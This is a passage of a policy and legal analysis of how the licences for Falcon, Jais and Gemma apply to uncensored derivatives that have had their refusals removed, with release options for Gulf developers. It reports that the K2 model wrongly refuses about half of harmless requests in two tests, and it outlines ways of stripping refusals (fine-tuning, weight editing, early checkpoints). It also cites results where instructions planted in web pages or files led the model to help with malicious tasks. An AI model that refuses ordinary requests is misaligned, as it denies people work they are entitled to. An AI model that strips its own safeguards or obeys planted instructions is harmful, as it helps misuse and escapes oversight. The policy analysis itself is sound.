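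According to inception42's page, the Jais 2 8B chat model is licensed under Apache 2.0, with "inappropriate use cases" listed separately. Apache 2.0 allows anyone to publish an uncensored version of the model if they keep the notices and mark their changes. The *Jais 2* paper describes the licence for the whole family, including the 70B model, only as "commercially permissive".

The licensing is more complicated for the six models that the Jais team adapted from Llama 2, a base and a chat version at each of three sizes. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who distributes Llama 2 or a derivative to give the recipient a copy of the agreement. Use of the Llama materials must also comply with Meta's acceptable use policy, which is much longer than TII's and covers weapons, malware, fraud and impersonation, among other things.

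Meta lets developers own the changes they make to Llama 2 but keeps its ownership of the original. It does not give them the right to sublicense Llama 2, meaning to grant others rights in it on their own terms. Inception can therefore put its own contribution under Apache 2.0, but that should not release anyone from Meta's terms for the rest. The team retrained all the weights on Arabic, English and code, so perhaps none of the original values survived unchanged. The result is still a derivative in the ordinary sense, because the training started from Llama 2 and kept much of what it had learned.

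Meta's terms therefore probably bind people who use or alter the adapted Jais models, though many of them may not know it. The model card states that the adapted models are built on Llama 2 but gives only the Apache licence and doesn't include Meta's notice. Meta asks for that notice in a separate text file, so its absence from the card does not by itself put Inception in breach.

Meta's policy would make little practical difference to someone who wanted to uncensor an adapted Jais. It bans many harmful uses but has no rule against removing safety training. The closest clause forbids people to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their system, and a publisher who clearly labels a model as uncensored has arguably met that requirement.

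### The later Falcon terms, clause by clause

The licences for Falcon 180B, Falcon 2, Falcon Mamba and Falcon 3 share core terms that TII adapted from Apache 2.0. Clause 2.1 gives everyone a permanent, worldwide copyright licence to reproduce the model, make derivatives and distribute them. Fine-tuning a model or editing its weights creates a derivative, so huihui-ai did not need to ask TII before altering Falcon 3.

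The copyright licence is also "irrevocable", so TII cannot withdraw Falcon 3 just because it regrets the release or dislikes what others have made from it. It can publish its next model on different terms. The grant still depends on users meeting the licence's conditions.

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), which applies to Falcon 3, repeats the four bans from 2023. Users must not break any applicable law, exploit or harm minors or other living beings, spread provably false information to hurt others, or defame, disparage or harass people.

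These bans only partly overlap with what a chat model refuses. Sending the fake bank message to get someone's PIN would break the first rule and probably the third. Where the request is legal, a novelist who asks for a villain's speech or a curious person who asks how a bomb works breaks none of the rules, though many chat models would decline. The ban on disparaging others could cover a nasty restaurant review, which almost any chat model will write. TII did not require users to keep the refusals, although they stop some of the uses it forbids.

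Clause 4.1 requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the policy's restrictions as enforceable terms in any licence or other agreement that covers it. Distributors must also provide a copy of TII's licence, keep its notices and mark changed files prominently. These duties apply to redistributors such as bartowski and mradermacher as well as to the producer who removed the refusals.

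Clause 6.1 requires any public statement about a derivative to credit TII prominently. For Falcon 3, the statement must say that the derivative "is built using artificial intelligence technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". The clause makes no exception for derivatives that TII might not want to be associated with, so the maker of an uncensored Falcon 3 must also credit TII in public statements about it. People can ask TII for a reasonable adjustment to the wording.

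The credit requirement might not apply to a model edited automatically. The licence defines a derivative as a work whose changes amount to "an original work of authorship", wording that comes from Apache 2.0 and suits software written by people. Running a ready-made program that suppresses refusals may not involve enough creativity to produce a derivative in this sense. The result would then be a modified copy of TII's own model, and the credit requirement would not apply. The flow-down clause and the use policy still would, because they cover the original as well as its derivatives.

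Under clause 5.3, TII can update the policy, and users are to monitor the web page where it is published. A participant in *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* complained that TII could put a successful company out of business by adding one line. TII could also forbid the removal of refusals. It is unclear how far such a change would bind people who already had the model. They accepted TII's right to update the policy, but a court might hesitate to let TII cut back an irrevocable right to make derivatives by changing a web page.

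### Does removing refusals conflict with the policy?

The best argument that TII already forbids uncensored derivatives rests on clause 5.2, which bars people from using the model, a derivative or any output "to create other works for any purpose which conflicts with" the policy. An uncensored Falcon is a work created using Falcon. If its purpose is to help with things the policy forbids, making it would be a breach even if nobody ever used it. The clause also covers indirect use, which gives TII some basis for this argument.

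The word "purpose" is a problem for the argument, because the maker of a general-purpose uncensored model can name many lawful purposes, as Hartford did. Knowing that some people will misuse a product is different from making it for them, even if, as TII could reply, the misuse is predictable.

The phrase "other works" also counts against this reading. Elsewhere the licence uses "Derivative Work" for altered versions of the model. Clause 5.2 lists these derivatives among the things people might use, then refers to "other works" they might create. The phrase most naturally means texts, programs or separate models made with Falcon's help. The wording is not decisive, but courts in many countries interpret an ambiguous standard contract against the party that wrote it, here TII.

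Clause 5.2 would apply more clearly to a specialised model. If someone trained Falcon 3 to write scam messages and advertised it to criminals, the purpose would be obvious, and both the new model and its output would conflict with the policy. Removing refusals to make a general-purpose derivative like huihui-ai's does not appear to breach the licence.

Since November 2025, TII has set a broader rule in the terms for its Falcon mobile app, which forbid users to "attempt to bypass safety systems or access controls". TII runs the app's model itself and can suspend accounts. TII's licences for its model weights contain no similar rule.

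### Three altered models

Hartford's WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon models from 2023 are the easiest to assess. If Hartford obtained the 7B and 40B base models under Apache 2.0, he was allowed to train and publish the derivatives and had no use policy to pass on. Hartford's 40B model was reportedly released under an Apache licence, which is consistent with this.

If Hartford started before TII dropped the royalty licence, a non-commercial release would have had to carry that licence, credit TII and link to the training data, so an Apache label would have been a mistake. The mistake would matter little now, because anyone could have taken the same base models again under Apache 2.0. Neither licence restricted what the finished model could write.

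The altered Falcon 3 models have to meet more conditions. The word "abliterated" in the names of huihui-ai's versions distinguishes them from TII's originals, and several pages for these models and their compressed copies carry TII's licence label.

A label naming the licence probably does not satisfy clause 4.1 by itself, because the clause requires a copy of the licence and legally binding restrictions on recipients. A publisher could argue that the label incorporates the licence's terms by reference. The publisher could cure any such breach without changing the model, by adding the licence file, the notice of changes and the credit line.

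The clearest breach is the relabelling of a later derivative of huihui-ai's 10B model as Apache 2.0 by that derivative's developer. Clause 4.2 lets people choose different terms for their modifications, or for a derivative as a whole, but only if they also meet TII's conditions. Apache 2.0 contains no use restrictions, so a bare Apache label drops the policy that the developer had to pass on. Someone who downloads this version has no reason to think TII forbids anything.

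The clause applies whether or not a derivative refuses requests. A developer who made Falcon 3 more cautious and released it under Apache 2.0 would have committed the same breach, while an uncensored version released with the right documents would comply.

Whether TII's restrictions still bind people who download the relabelled model depends on whether TII owns copyright in the weights. If it does, the developer could not pass on more rights than TII had granted, and users would still need to comply with TII's terms. If it does not, the restrictions are only contractual, and would bind the developer who accepted them but probably not someone who saw only an Apache label.

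### Google's ban on circumventing safety filters

Google's early terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, are more explicit. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters" and forbids intentionally making Gemma, or a model derived from it, act against the policy. It also bans a long list of content, including malware, scams, hatred and sexually explicit material.

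Even this wording leaves some doubt, because a "filter" often means a separate program that screens messages, while Gemma's refusals are in its weights. Someone could also remove those refusals without asking the model for anything forbidden. Still, Google would have a much better case than TII against anyone who published an edited Gemma with the stated aim of bypassing its safety training.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) also give the company stronger remedies. Google may end the agreement if a user breaks any term, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. Google also reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could do this to a model running offline.

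The table compares the main licences. "Passing on terms" covers what anyone who redistributes an altered model must give recipients or require of them.

| Licence | Forbidden uses | Passing on terms | Termination for breach | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B and 40B, May 2023 | None listed | Same licence, if non-commercial | No clause | Not specified |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Copy of licence and notices | No clause | Not specified |
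| Falcon 180B | Four, plus API hosting without permission | Use policy, hosting limits and copy of licence | No clause | Not specified |
| Falcon 2, Falcon Mamba and Falcon 3 | Four | Use policy and copy of licence | No clause | Not specified |
| Llama 2 | Long list | Copy of agreement | Yes, with deletion | California |
| Gemma before version 4 | Long list, including circumventing safety filters | Use policy and copy of agreement | Yes, with deletion | California |

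People have made many uncensored versions of Gemma despite the explicit ban. Google dropped the ban for new models in April 2026, when its *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the latest generation would come under Apache 2.0 so that developers would not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. TII had earlier made the opposite change, moving from Apache 2.0 to a more restrictive licence for Falcon 180B.

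### What TII could do about a breach

Copyright would be TII's strongest tool, but it may not cover model weights. It normally protects things people create, such as text, images and program code. TII's engineers chose the training data, design and settings, but an algorithm calculated the billions of numbers that make up the model. A court might find enough human creativity in those choices, or it might treat the weights as the product of an automatic process. The law on this is unsettled in most countries. Naming TII as the copyright owner in the licence does not settle the question, because TII can license only the rights it has.

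If copyright does apply, the flow-down clause is probably enforceable. Clause 4.1 allows people to distribute the model "provided that" they meet its conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that similar wording in an open-source software licence created real conditions, so a person who ignored them could be infringing copyright. TII could then ask a court to stop the distribution, or send takedown notices to hubs. The ban on harmful uses is in a different clause, which states what users must do without using the word "condition", so a court might treat a violation as only a breach of contract.

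Without copyright, TII would have to rely on contract and show that the person had agreed to the licence. This is easier for Falcon 180B, because visitors must accept the terms before downloading it. Someone who gets an altered Falcon 3 from Ollama may never have seen TII's licence. To get damages, TII would also have to prove a loss, which could be hard because it gives the model away.

The later licences contain only one termination clause, for users who bring patent lawsuits over the model. They do not say which country's law applies or which courts should hear a dispute, whereas Meta's and Google's terms specify California for both. An institute in Abu Dhabi that wanted to sue an anonymous developer in an unknown country would first have to find the developer, then argue over which courts should hear the case.

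It is unclear whether TII or Inception has ever complained to a hub or developer about an altered model. The Ollama listing for the altered Falcon 3 was still online in 2026, more than a year after its release, so any complaint to Ollama had not led to its removal. TII may see no reason to act because, on the reading above, the model's existence does not breach the licence, and missing paperwork would hardly justify a lawsuit.

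Evidence from other models suggests that people readily ignore licences when nobody enforces them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin and colleagues, examined 52 commercial websites that ran on 98 uncensored open models. Of these models, 25 (25.5%) had licences that did not allow commercial use, and they appeared on 25 of the sites, nearly half. Such licences were less common among the ordinary open models on the same sites, at nine of roughly 75.

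The researchers checked only whether a licence allowed commercial use, not whether a site produced content that a use policy forbids. They classed 21 of the uncensored models as having licences that allow commercial use with limits, such as Gemma's and Llama's. Gemma's policy bans sexually explicit chatbots, and erotic role-play was the most common service on these sites, so the true share of models used in breach may well be higher than 25.5%. The licences of another ten models were unknown.

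None of this involved TII's own licences, which are not among the 16 types the study lists. A ban on commercial use is also easier to check than TII's Falcon policy, because an outsider can see that a website charges money. To detect a breach of its policy, TII would have to know what someone generated on a private computer and why. If businesses with public websites ignore a commercial-use ban, TII's policy is unlikely to restrain anonymous users.

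### What UAE and EU law add

Criminal law applies whatever the licence allows. The UAE's main cybercrime law, Federal Decree-Law No. 34 of 2021, covers hacking, online fraud, online defamation and spreading false news. Anyone who used an altered Falcon for these purposes in the UAE could be prosecuted, and would also break TII's policy, whose first rule forbids illegal uses.

The effect of that rule depends on where the user is. UAE law punishes some speech, such as insults to religion or the state, that is legal in many other countries. The same reply from an uncensored model could therefore put a user in Dubai in breach of the Falcon licence but not a user in Berlin.

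The cybercrime law predates the current generation of chatbots and, as enacted, has no specific offence of removing a model's refusals. It punishes people who create or modify a bot to spread false news in the UAE. That might cover someone who altered Falcon for a disinformation campaign, if a court counted a language model as a bot. The offence requires intent, so a general-purpose edit like huihui-ai's would not obviously qualify. UAE authorities would also struggle to identify and reach a pseudonymous developer abroad.

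The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these requirements. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a supplier, but their duties cover only the modification.

European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. TII trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, and further training needs about the same computing per token, so a modifier would have to train it on more than a trillion additional tokens to cross the threshold. Fine-tuning to remove refusals usually takes a tiny fraction of this, and direct editing takes even less.

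The Act's strictest duties, which include testing a model for severe risks and reducing them, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token, which gives 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴, for Falcon 180B. The largest Falcon is therefore well below the threshold, as are the smaller ones that people have altered.

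A company that builds a product on an uncensored Falcon and offers it in the EU has separate obligations under the EU AI Act, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine. Someone who runs the same model at home for private purposes has almost none, because the Act's rules for those who operate AI systems exclude personal, non-professional use.

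## Release choices for Gulf developers

Any restriction on Falcon or Jais would reduce the benefits the developers hope to gain by publishing weights. They and UAE officials have said these benefits include international influence, wide use, talent, better AI in Arabic and less dependence on foreign suppliers.

### Why the UAE publishes weights

Influence was part of the case for releasing Falcon openly from the start. CXO Insight Middle East's *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches Open-Source "Falcon 40B"* (2023) presented the release as strengthening TII's "growing international influence" in AI. *The UAE's big bet on openness is paying off*, which TII republished on its website, uses the phrase "a tool of soft power". In Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, TII's chief AI researcher, Hakim Hacid, called open source a "strategic differentiator" and described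 Falcon as a trusted and transparent alternative to other countries' models.

That influence depends on other people using the models. Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo had signed deals to use the UAE's models by 2024, according to *Faisal Al Bannai*, TIME's profile of the head of TII's parent council. Al Bannai has usually spoken of fairness. When TII launched Falcon 3, he said keeping such models accessible to everyone reflected a commitment to "global equity and inclusive innovation".

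Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, credited Falcon 3 partly to the institute's success in attracting talented researchers. In February 2026, Computer Weekly reported that Aaraj also saw the open-source strategy as one reason TII could compete with much larger companies. Open releases may well help with recruitment, because researchers like work they can publish, but neither of Aaraj's statements is evidence that they do.

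The Jais partners release their models mainly to support the Arabic language. Preslav Nakov, a professor at MBZUAI, said at the launch of Jais 2 that a shortage of good data had long left Arabic underserved. Ashish Koshy, who runs G42's subsidiary Inception, expected the model to speed up innovation for millions of people in the region. Inception had earlier hoped that its 2024 models would help Arabic research and that other developers could apply the same methods to languages with little training text.

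Independence has become a more prominent theme. Computer Weekly described the Falcon Foundation as a way to reduce dependence on external suppliers. In October 2026, Al Bayan quoted Al Bannai as saying that having these capabilities in the UAE gave the country real freedom to set its own priorities.

Not all of these goals require open weights. The UAE can be independent by owning a model without publishing it, and TII cited sovereignty when it launched Falcon-Emirati, which it offered through its own chat service. Al Bannai told TIME in 2024 that the country also planned proprietary models trained on private data such as hospital records. Foreign users need the weights to be independent, because a ministry in Serbia, for example, can keep running a downloaded Falcon even if TII changes its policy or closes its service.

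The UAE still depends on American hardware to train its open-weight models. The Jais partners trained Jais 2 on Cerebras machines, and TII trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud. It is unclear whether the UAE's terms for obtaining American chips restrict what its laboratories can publish.

### K2, ALLaM and Fanar

MBZUAI has moved furthest towards openness. It released K2 Think, a 32B reasoning model, with G42 in 2025. K2 Think V2, a 70B successor that Fast Company Middle East described as fully open, followed in January 2026. K2 Horizon, the model family behind Jais 3, came out in September. According to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), Eric Xing told Reuters that he wanted to set a reference point for "a truly open model release" and show policymakers that an open model could also be competitive.

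The K2 technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories. The models are under the Apache 2.0 licence. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, so researchers can use the series to study how a behaviour such as refusal develops. Someone who wants a model that never refuses can also start from an early checkpoint, perhaps one saved before the model had learned to refuse much. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a similar release, with checkpoints from every stage but only samples of the training data.

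Saudi Arabia took a more cautious approach with its first ALLaM model. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) built it on Llama 2 and licensed it to IBM's Middle East branch in April 2024. The licence agreement, *اتفاقية ترخيص (علّام 1)*, covers only that first version. It requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy and forbids them to use ALLaM or its output to improve other language models. SDAIA can end the agreement over a breach, and Saudi law applies. TII's licences do not allow TII to end them over a breach, and they do not specify which country's law applies.

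Qatar's Fanar 2.0 also adapts an existing model to Arabic. The Jais 3 team tested models from Fanar and ALLaM alongside its own and published how often each turned down harmful requests. It used 1,254 Arabic prompts by native speakers and 300 English prompts from HarmBench, a standard test. The table shows the percentage of requests that each unmodified model did not fulfil.

| Model | Arabic requests | English requests |
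|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 7B | 87.8 | 70.8 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 88.2 | 55.5 |
| Jais 2 8B | 89.0 | 81.3 |
| Jais 2 70B | 88.1 | 71.0 |
| Jais 3 7B | 92.4 | 96.0 |
| Jais 3 32B | 93.1 | 97.5 |
| ALLaM 7B | 94.1 | 92.0 |
| Fanar 1 9B | 95.8 | 89.5 |
| Fanar 2 27B | 94.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 91.6 | 84.5 |

TII's original release of Falcon-H1 34B fulfilled 44.5% of the harmful English requests, so people can often get harmful answers without an uncensored version. Removing all its refusals could raise that share by at most 55.5 percentage points, compared with 96 points for Jais 3 7B.

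The English scores are probably too favorable to weak models, because a reply that tried to help but contained nothing useful counted as a refusal. The Jais team also ran the comparison itself, with one of Google's Gemma models as the judge. But on HarmBench, that model's judgments matched those of the benchmark's official classifier 98% of the time.

### Why the altered models may matter little

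The argument for leaving release policy unchanged is based on marginal risk. The altered Falcon 3 models appear to add very little harm, whether the task is difficult or easy.

Falcon models are too weak to help much with difficult tasks. The Jais 3 team gave a range of models ten tests of agent work, in which a model uses software to complete a task in several steps. Falcon-H1 7B, which is newer than Falcon 3, scored zero on seven of them, including Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which involves repairing real software. Qwen3.5 9B scored 29.2% and 50.8% on those two. Neither test measures hacking, but a criminal who wanted an automated hacking assistant would be very unlikely to choose a model that fails at ordinary programming.

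Thousands of other uncensored models can do easy tasks, such as writing the fake bank message, as well as an altered Falcon 3 can, and many write better. If every altered Falcon disappeared, a fraudster would lose almost nothing, and few people would probably notice, given the low download figures.

Any open-weight developer can argue that withholding its models would change little because others are available. Alibaba can point to Llama, Meta to Qwen, and TII to both, so nobody takes responsibility for a supply that all of them created. This is a fair criticism of open-weight developers as a group, but it gives TII little reason to act alone, since its share of the supply is tiny.

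Other uncensored models can replace a Falcon or Jais derivative only if they are as good for the same purpose. Someone who wants to deceive people in Arabic, or who has only a laptop, may find that only some of them are suitable.

### Whether Arabic ability makes a difference

Falcon 3 does not officially support Arabic, so the argument based on Arabic ability hardly applies to the altered models people have published. It applies to Jais, for which searches found no uncensored version, and to TII's newer Arabic models.

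General-purpose models tend to be worse in Arabic. The Jais 3 team cites a multilingual exam on which Llama 3.3 70B scored 14.7 points lower in Arabic than in English, Gemma 3 27B 7.8 points lower and Qwen3 32B 6.9 points lower. It also cites studies that found further weaknesses in dialects. In the team's own tests, extra Arabic training raised the average Arabic score of the K2 Horizon models by 9 to 35 points, and Jais 3 led or matched the best open models of every size. TII reported that Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of the Emirati dialect, higher than every open model TII compared it with.

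The advantage is smaller on practical work. Qwen3.8 27B scored 78.6% on tasks with Arabic documents and spreadsheets and 55.8% on Arabic web research, while Jais 3 32B scored 71.8% and 51.5%. Gulf models do not clearly lead on local knowledge either. The K2 team tested models on a private set of questions about the UAE's leadership, and the largest K2 Horizon got 66.5% right, compared with 77.9% for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

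Developers can also add dialect skills to another model. In *MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026*, Gaber, Allam and colleagues (2026) trained several open models on five Arabic dialects. ALLaM did best on Egyptian, but Llama did best on Moroccan and Palestinian, and Aya, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, did best on Saudi and Syrian. The experiment does not show how Jais or Falcon would have done, but it suggests that someone with dialect data could start from a general-purpose model, including an already uncensored one.

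Scam messages in natural Emirati Arabic may be more convincing than ones in stiff formal Arabic, so fluency in dialect could matter a great deal in fraud. No one seems to have tested whether an uncensored Jais would write more persuasive scams than an uncensored Qwen. Until someone does, Jais's Arabic ability is a plausible reason to take extra care with it, but weak evidence that it would do more harm.

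### The developers' reputation

A state-backed developer could suffer if its name became attached to fraud or extremist propaganda. TII wants other governments to trust Falcon, and Falcon's licence requires makers of derivatives to credit TII publicly. A scandal over an uncensored Falcon could therefore harm TII's relations with a client government as well as its sales.

There is little evidence that uncensored derivatives have hurt the reputation of Falcon or Jais. The known studies of malicious applications do not name either model in any of their cases. Llama and Qwen are among the model families people uncensor most often, yet developers still build on both, and SDAIA and the Jais team have each used Llama. Uncensored versions evidently don't drive away technical users, though a foreign ministry might react differently.

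Trying to suppress uncensored versions could also damage a developer's reputation. Jais 2 was trained on guidelines for discussing Arab governments, so some people might want an altered version to avoid its political caution. If a UAE institution had such a version taken down, critics could reasonably call it censorship, even if the institution's main concern was fraud.

### The precedent for stronger models

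The most serious concern is that the UAE will release much more capable models in the same way, which it has already begun to do. Falcon-H1 7B, released in May 2025, scored zero on both Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Jais 3 7B, released 17 months later, scored 46.4% on Terminal-Bench and 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified. It is still small enough to run on ordinary computers, and the K2 team publishes compressed copies of its own 7B model for Ollama and similar programs.

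The largest models have improved too. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored K2 Horizon 375B at 47 on its general index, 30 points higher than its predecessor.

The marginal-risk argument still holds for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, because anyone who can afford to run one can already use a stronger open model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored higher than the largest Jais 3 on nine of the ten agent tests, though by only 0.1 points on one of them.

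The argument is much weaker for small models. At about 4B and 7B parameters, Jais 3 beat every open model in the team's comparison, including Gemma 4 12B, on all ten agent tests. People also most often uncensor models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. If the team's results hold up, an uncensored Jais 3 7B, unlike the altered Falcon 3, would give laptop users a better agent than any of those alternatives, at least on these kinds of tasks.

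The K2 team's safety tests show that refusals already fail in agent work. The team gave the largest K2 Horizon model, unmodified, 254 malicious tasks involving websites, code, files and other tools. It judged that the model gave no usable help on 58.3% of them, so the model made real progress towards the harmful goal on the rest. The model gave usable help least often when a request was openly malicious. When harmful instructions were hidden in a web page or file that it read during a legitimate task, the share of tasks on which it gave no usable help fell to 37.5%.

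The team concluded that the model relies too heavily on the wording of an attack and too little on the effects of its own actions. The team advised against unattended use of any model in the family, though the Apache 2.0 license doesn't require users to follow that advice.

### What each option would have changed

Keeping the weights private was the only sure way for TII to prevent the altered Falcon 3 models. The table compares that choice with six others, including the one TII made.

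| Option | Likely effect on the altered Falcon 3 models | Main cost to openness |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged release | None | None |
| Licence clause against removing refusals | Makers in breach, but most copies probably still online | Some useful changes forbidden |
| Registration before download | TII holds contact details for the first downloader | No anonymous access |
| Worst-case testing before release | Release probably goes ahead | Time and expense |
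| Filtered training data | Altered models know less about the filtered subjects | Some useful knowledge lost |
| Delayed release | Altered models appear later | Users wait for an older model |
| Hosted service only | No altered models unless the weights leak | No local use or modification |

**Unchanged release** has mostly been TII's policy. Aletihad reported that when TII published Falcon-H1R in January 2026, it again put the weights on Hugging Face under its own licence. This is easy to defend for models as weak as Falcon 3, but a developer risks continuing out of habit after its models have become much more capable. Hacid told Rest of World that TII was building tools to observe how people use Falcon and prevent misuse, but such tools would not work on copies running offline.

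**A licence clause against removing refusals** would have put huihui-ai clearly in breach and given TII better grounds for a takedown notice. Google's experience with Gemma suggests that many people would have ignored the clause. Anyone could also have avoided it by training TII's base model to answer everything, since that model would have had few refusals to remove.

Such a clause could also block improvements. The largest K2 Horizon wrongly refused about half of the harmless requests in two especially difficult tests, so a hospital or newspaper might have good reason to make it refuse less. A clause could make exceptions, but TII would then have to decide which reductions were acceptable. TII has not adopted such a clause, although Hacid said it could add governance measures if safety concerns arose. MBZUAI would have to stop releasing K2 Horizon under Apache 2.0 to impose one.

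At least one Jais model has required **registration**. In March 2026, users had to log in, share contact details and accept conditions before downloading the 70B *Jais 2* chat model, which still had 2,009 downloads in a month. Registration helps show that a user accepted the terms, especially if the page displays them, as Meta's does with the Llama 2 licence. It also gives the developer someone to contact about a breach. If TII had required registration for Falcon 3, it would have had contact details for whoever ran the huihui-ai account, assuming the details were genuine.

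People who got the altered model from Ollama would never have seen TII's form. The Jais 2 gate has another weakness, because its page lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone who has the files republish them without a gate. The partners may have decided the form was not worth the trouble for smaller models. The compressed 8B copies required contact details in March, but by August Inception42's *Jais-2-8B-Chat-GGUF* showed no such requirement.

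If TII had done the kind of worst-case testing OpenAI did for gpt-oss, it would almost certainly have found little added risk and would probably have published the weights. The uncensored versions would still exist, but TII would have had evidence for its decision.

Each release raises the baseline for the next, so MBZUAI could keep passing a comparison with other open models by staying slightly behind Alibaba. A developer could address this by also setting an absolute limit on how much a model may help with, for example, biological weapons.

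The K2 team tested its model on a fixed set of prompts and tasks, with no attacker who adapted to the model's replies, and excluded biological, chemical and nuclear risks. The Jais 3 safety tests likewise measure how the released models respond, not what they could do after someone retrained them, although the Jais team cites research showing that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training.

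A developer may set out its policy on dangerous capabilities in a company-wide document rather than in a model's technical report. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 AI companies that had published safety frameworks by November 2025. The lack of a worst-case test in the K2 and Jais reports therefore does not show that their developers have no policy.

**Filtering the training data** would leave the weights open to everyone. The altered Falcon 3 models would still answer every request, but they would know less about the subjects TII had removed. This could make a real difference for biological weapons and almost none for scams. The drawback is that students and researchers would also get a model that knows less biology.

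Filtering could be unusually efficient for MBZUAI. The Jais team builds each Jais 3 model on a K2 Horizon model, so removing a subject from the K2 data would also affect Jais, provided the later Arabic training did not put it back. The filter would have to work properly in Arabic. While preparing its data, the Jais 3 team found that rules designed for English web pages discarded large amounts of good Arabic text, and an English filter for dangerous material could make similar mistakes.

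Hacid said that TII's safety work included removing harmful content, but did not say which content or at what stage. It is also unclear whether MBZUAI left dangerous subjects out of K2 Horizon's pretraining data, but the university published that data, so outsiders can check.

**Delaying the release** would have postponed the altered Falcon 3 models, which appeared in about the same month as the originals. After six months, fewer people might have altered them, since small models soon become outdated. TII would also have lost much of the publicity it wanted. At launch, it could advertise Falcon 3 10B as the best model under 13 billion parameters, which might no longer have been true six months later.

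Delaying a release achieves little unless the developer uses the time. Z.AI, for example, finished its safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. MBZUAI released K2 Horizon's weights on 3 September 2026, but the technical report containing the safety results described above dates from November. Publishing those results first would have let users see the warnings about unattended agents before they built anything.

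**Offering the strongest models only as a hosted service** gives the developer the most control. If TII had offered Falcon 3 only through its own website, huihui-ai would have had no weights to edit. But foreign governments and companies would have had to send their data to Abu Dhabi and rely on TII to keep the service running. Many would probably have chosen Qwen or Llama instead, which already had many uncensored versions. TII would have lost users without making uncensored models noticeably harder to find.

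A developer could reserve this option for models that fail a worst-case test and keep publishing the others. No Gulf developer is known to have announced such a rule. TII offers Falcon-Emirati as a service, but it is a 7B dialect model and TII gave no safety reason for the choice. The proprietary models that Al Bannai described in 2024 were meant to use private data. MBZUAI, by contrast, has published the weights of its strongest models, K2 Horizon 375B and the largest Jais 3.
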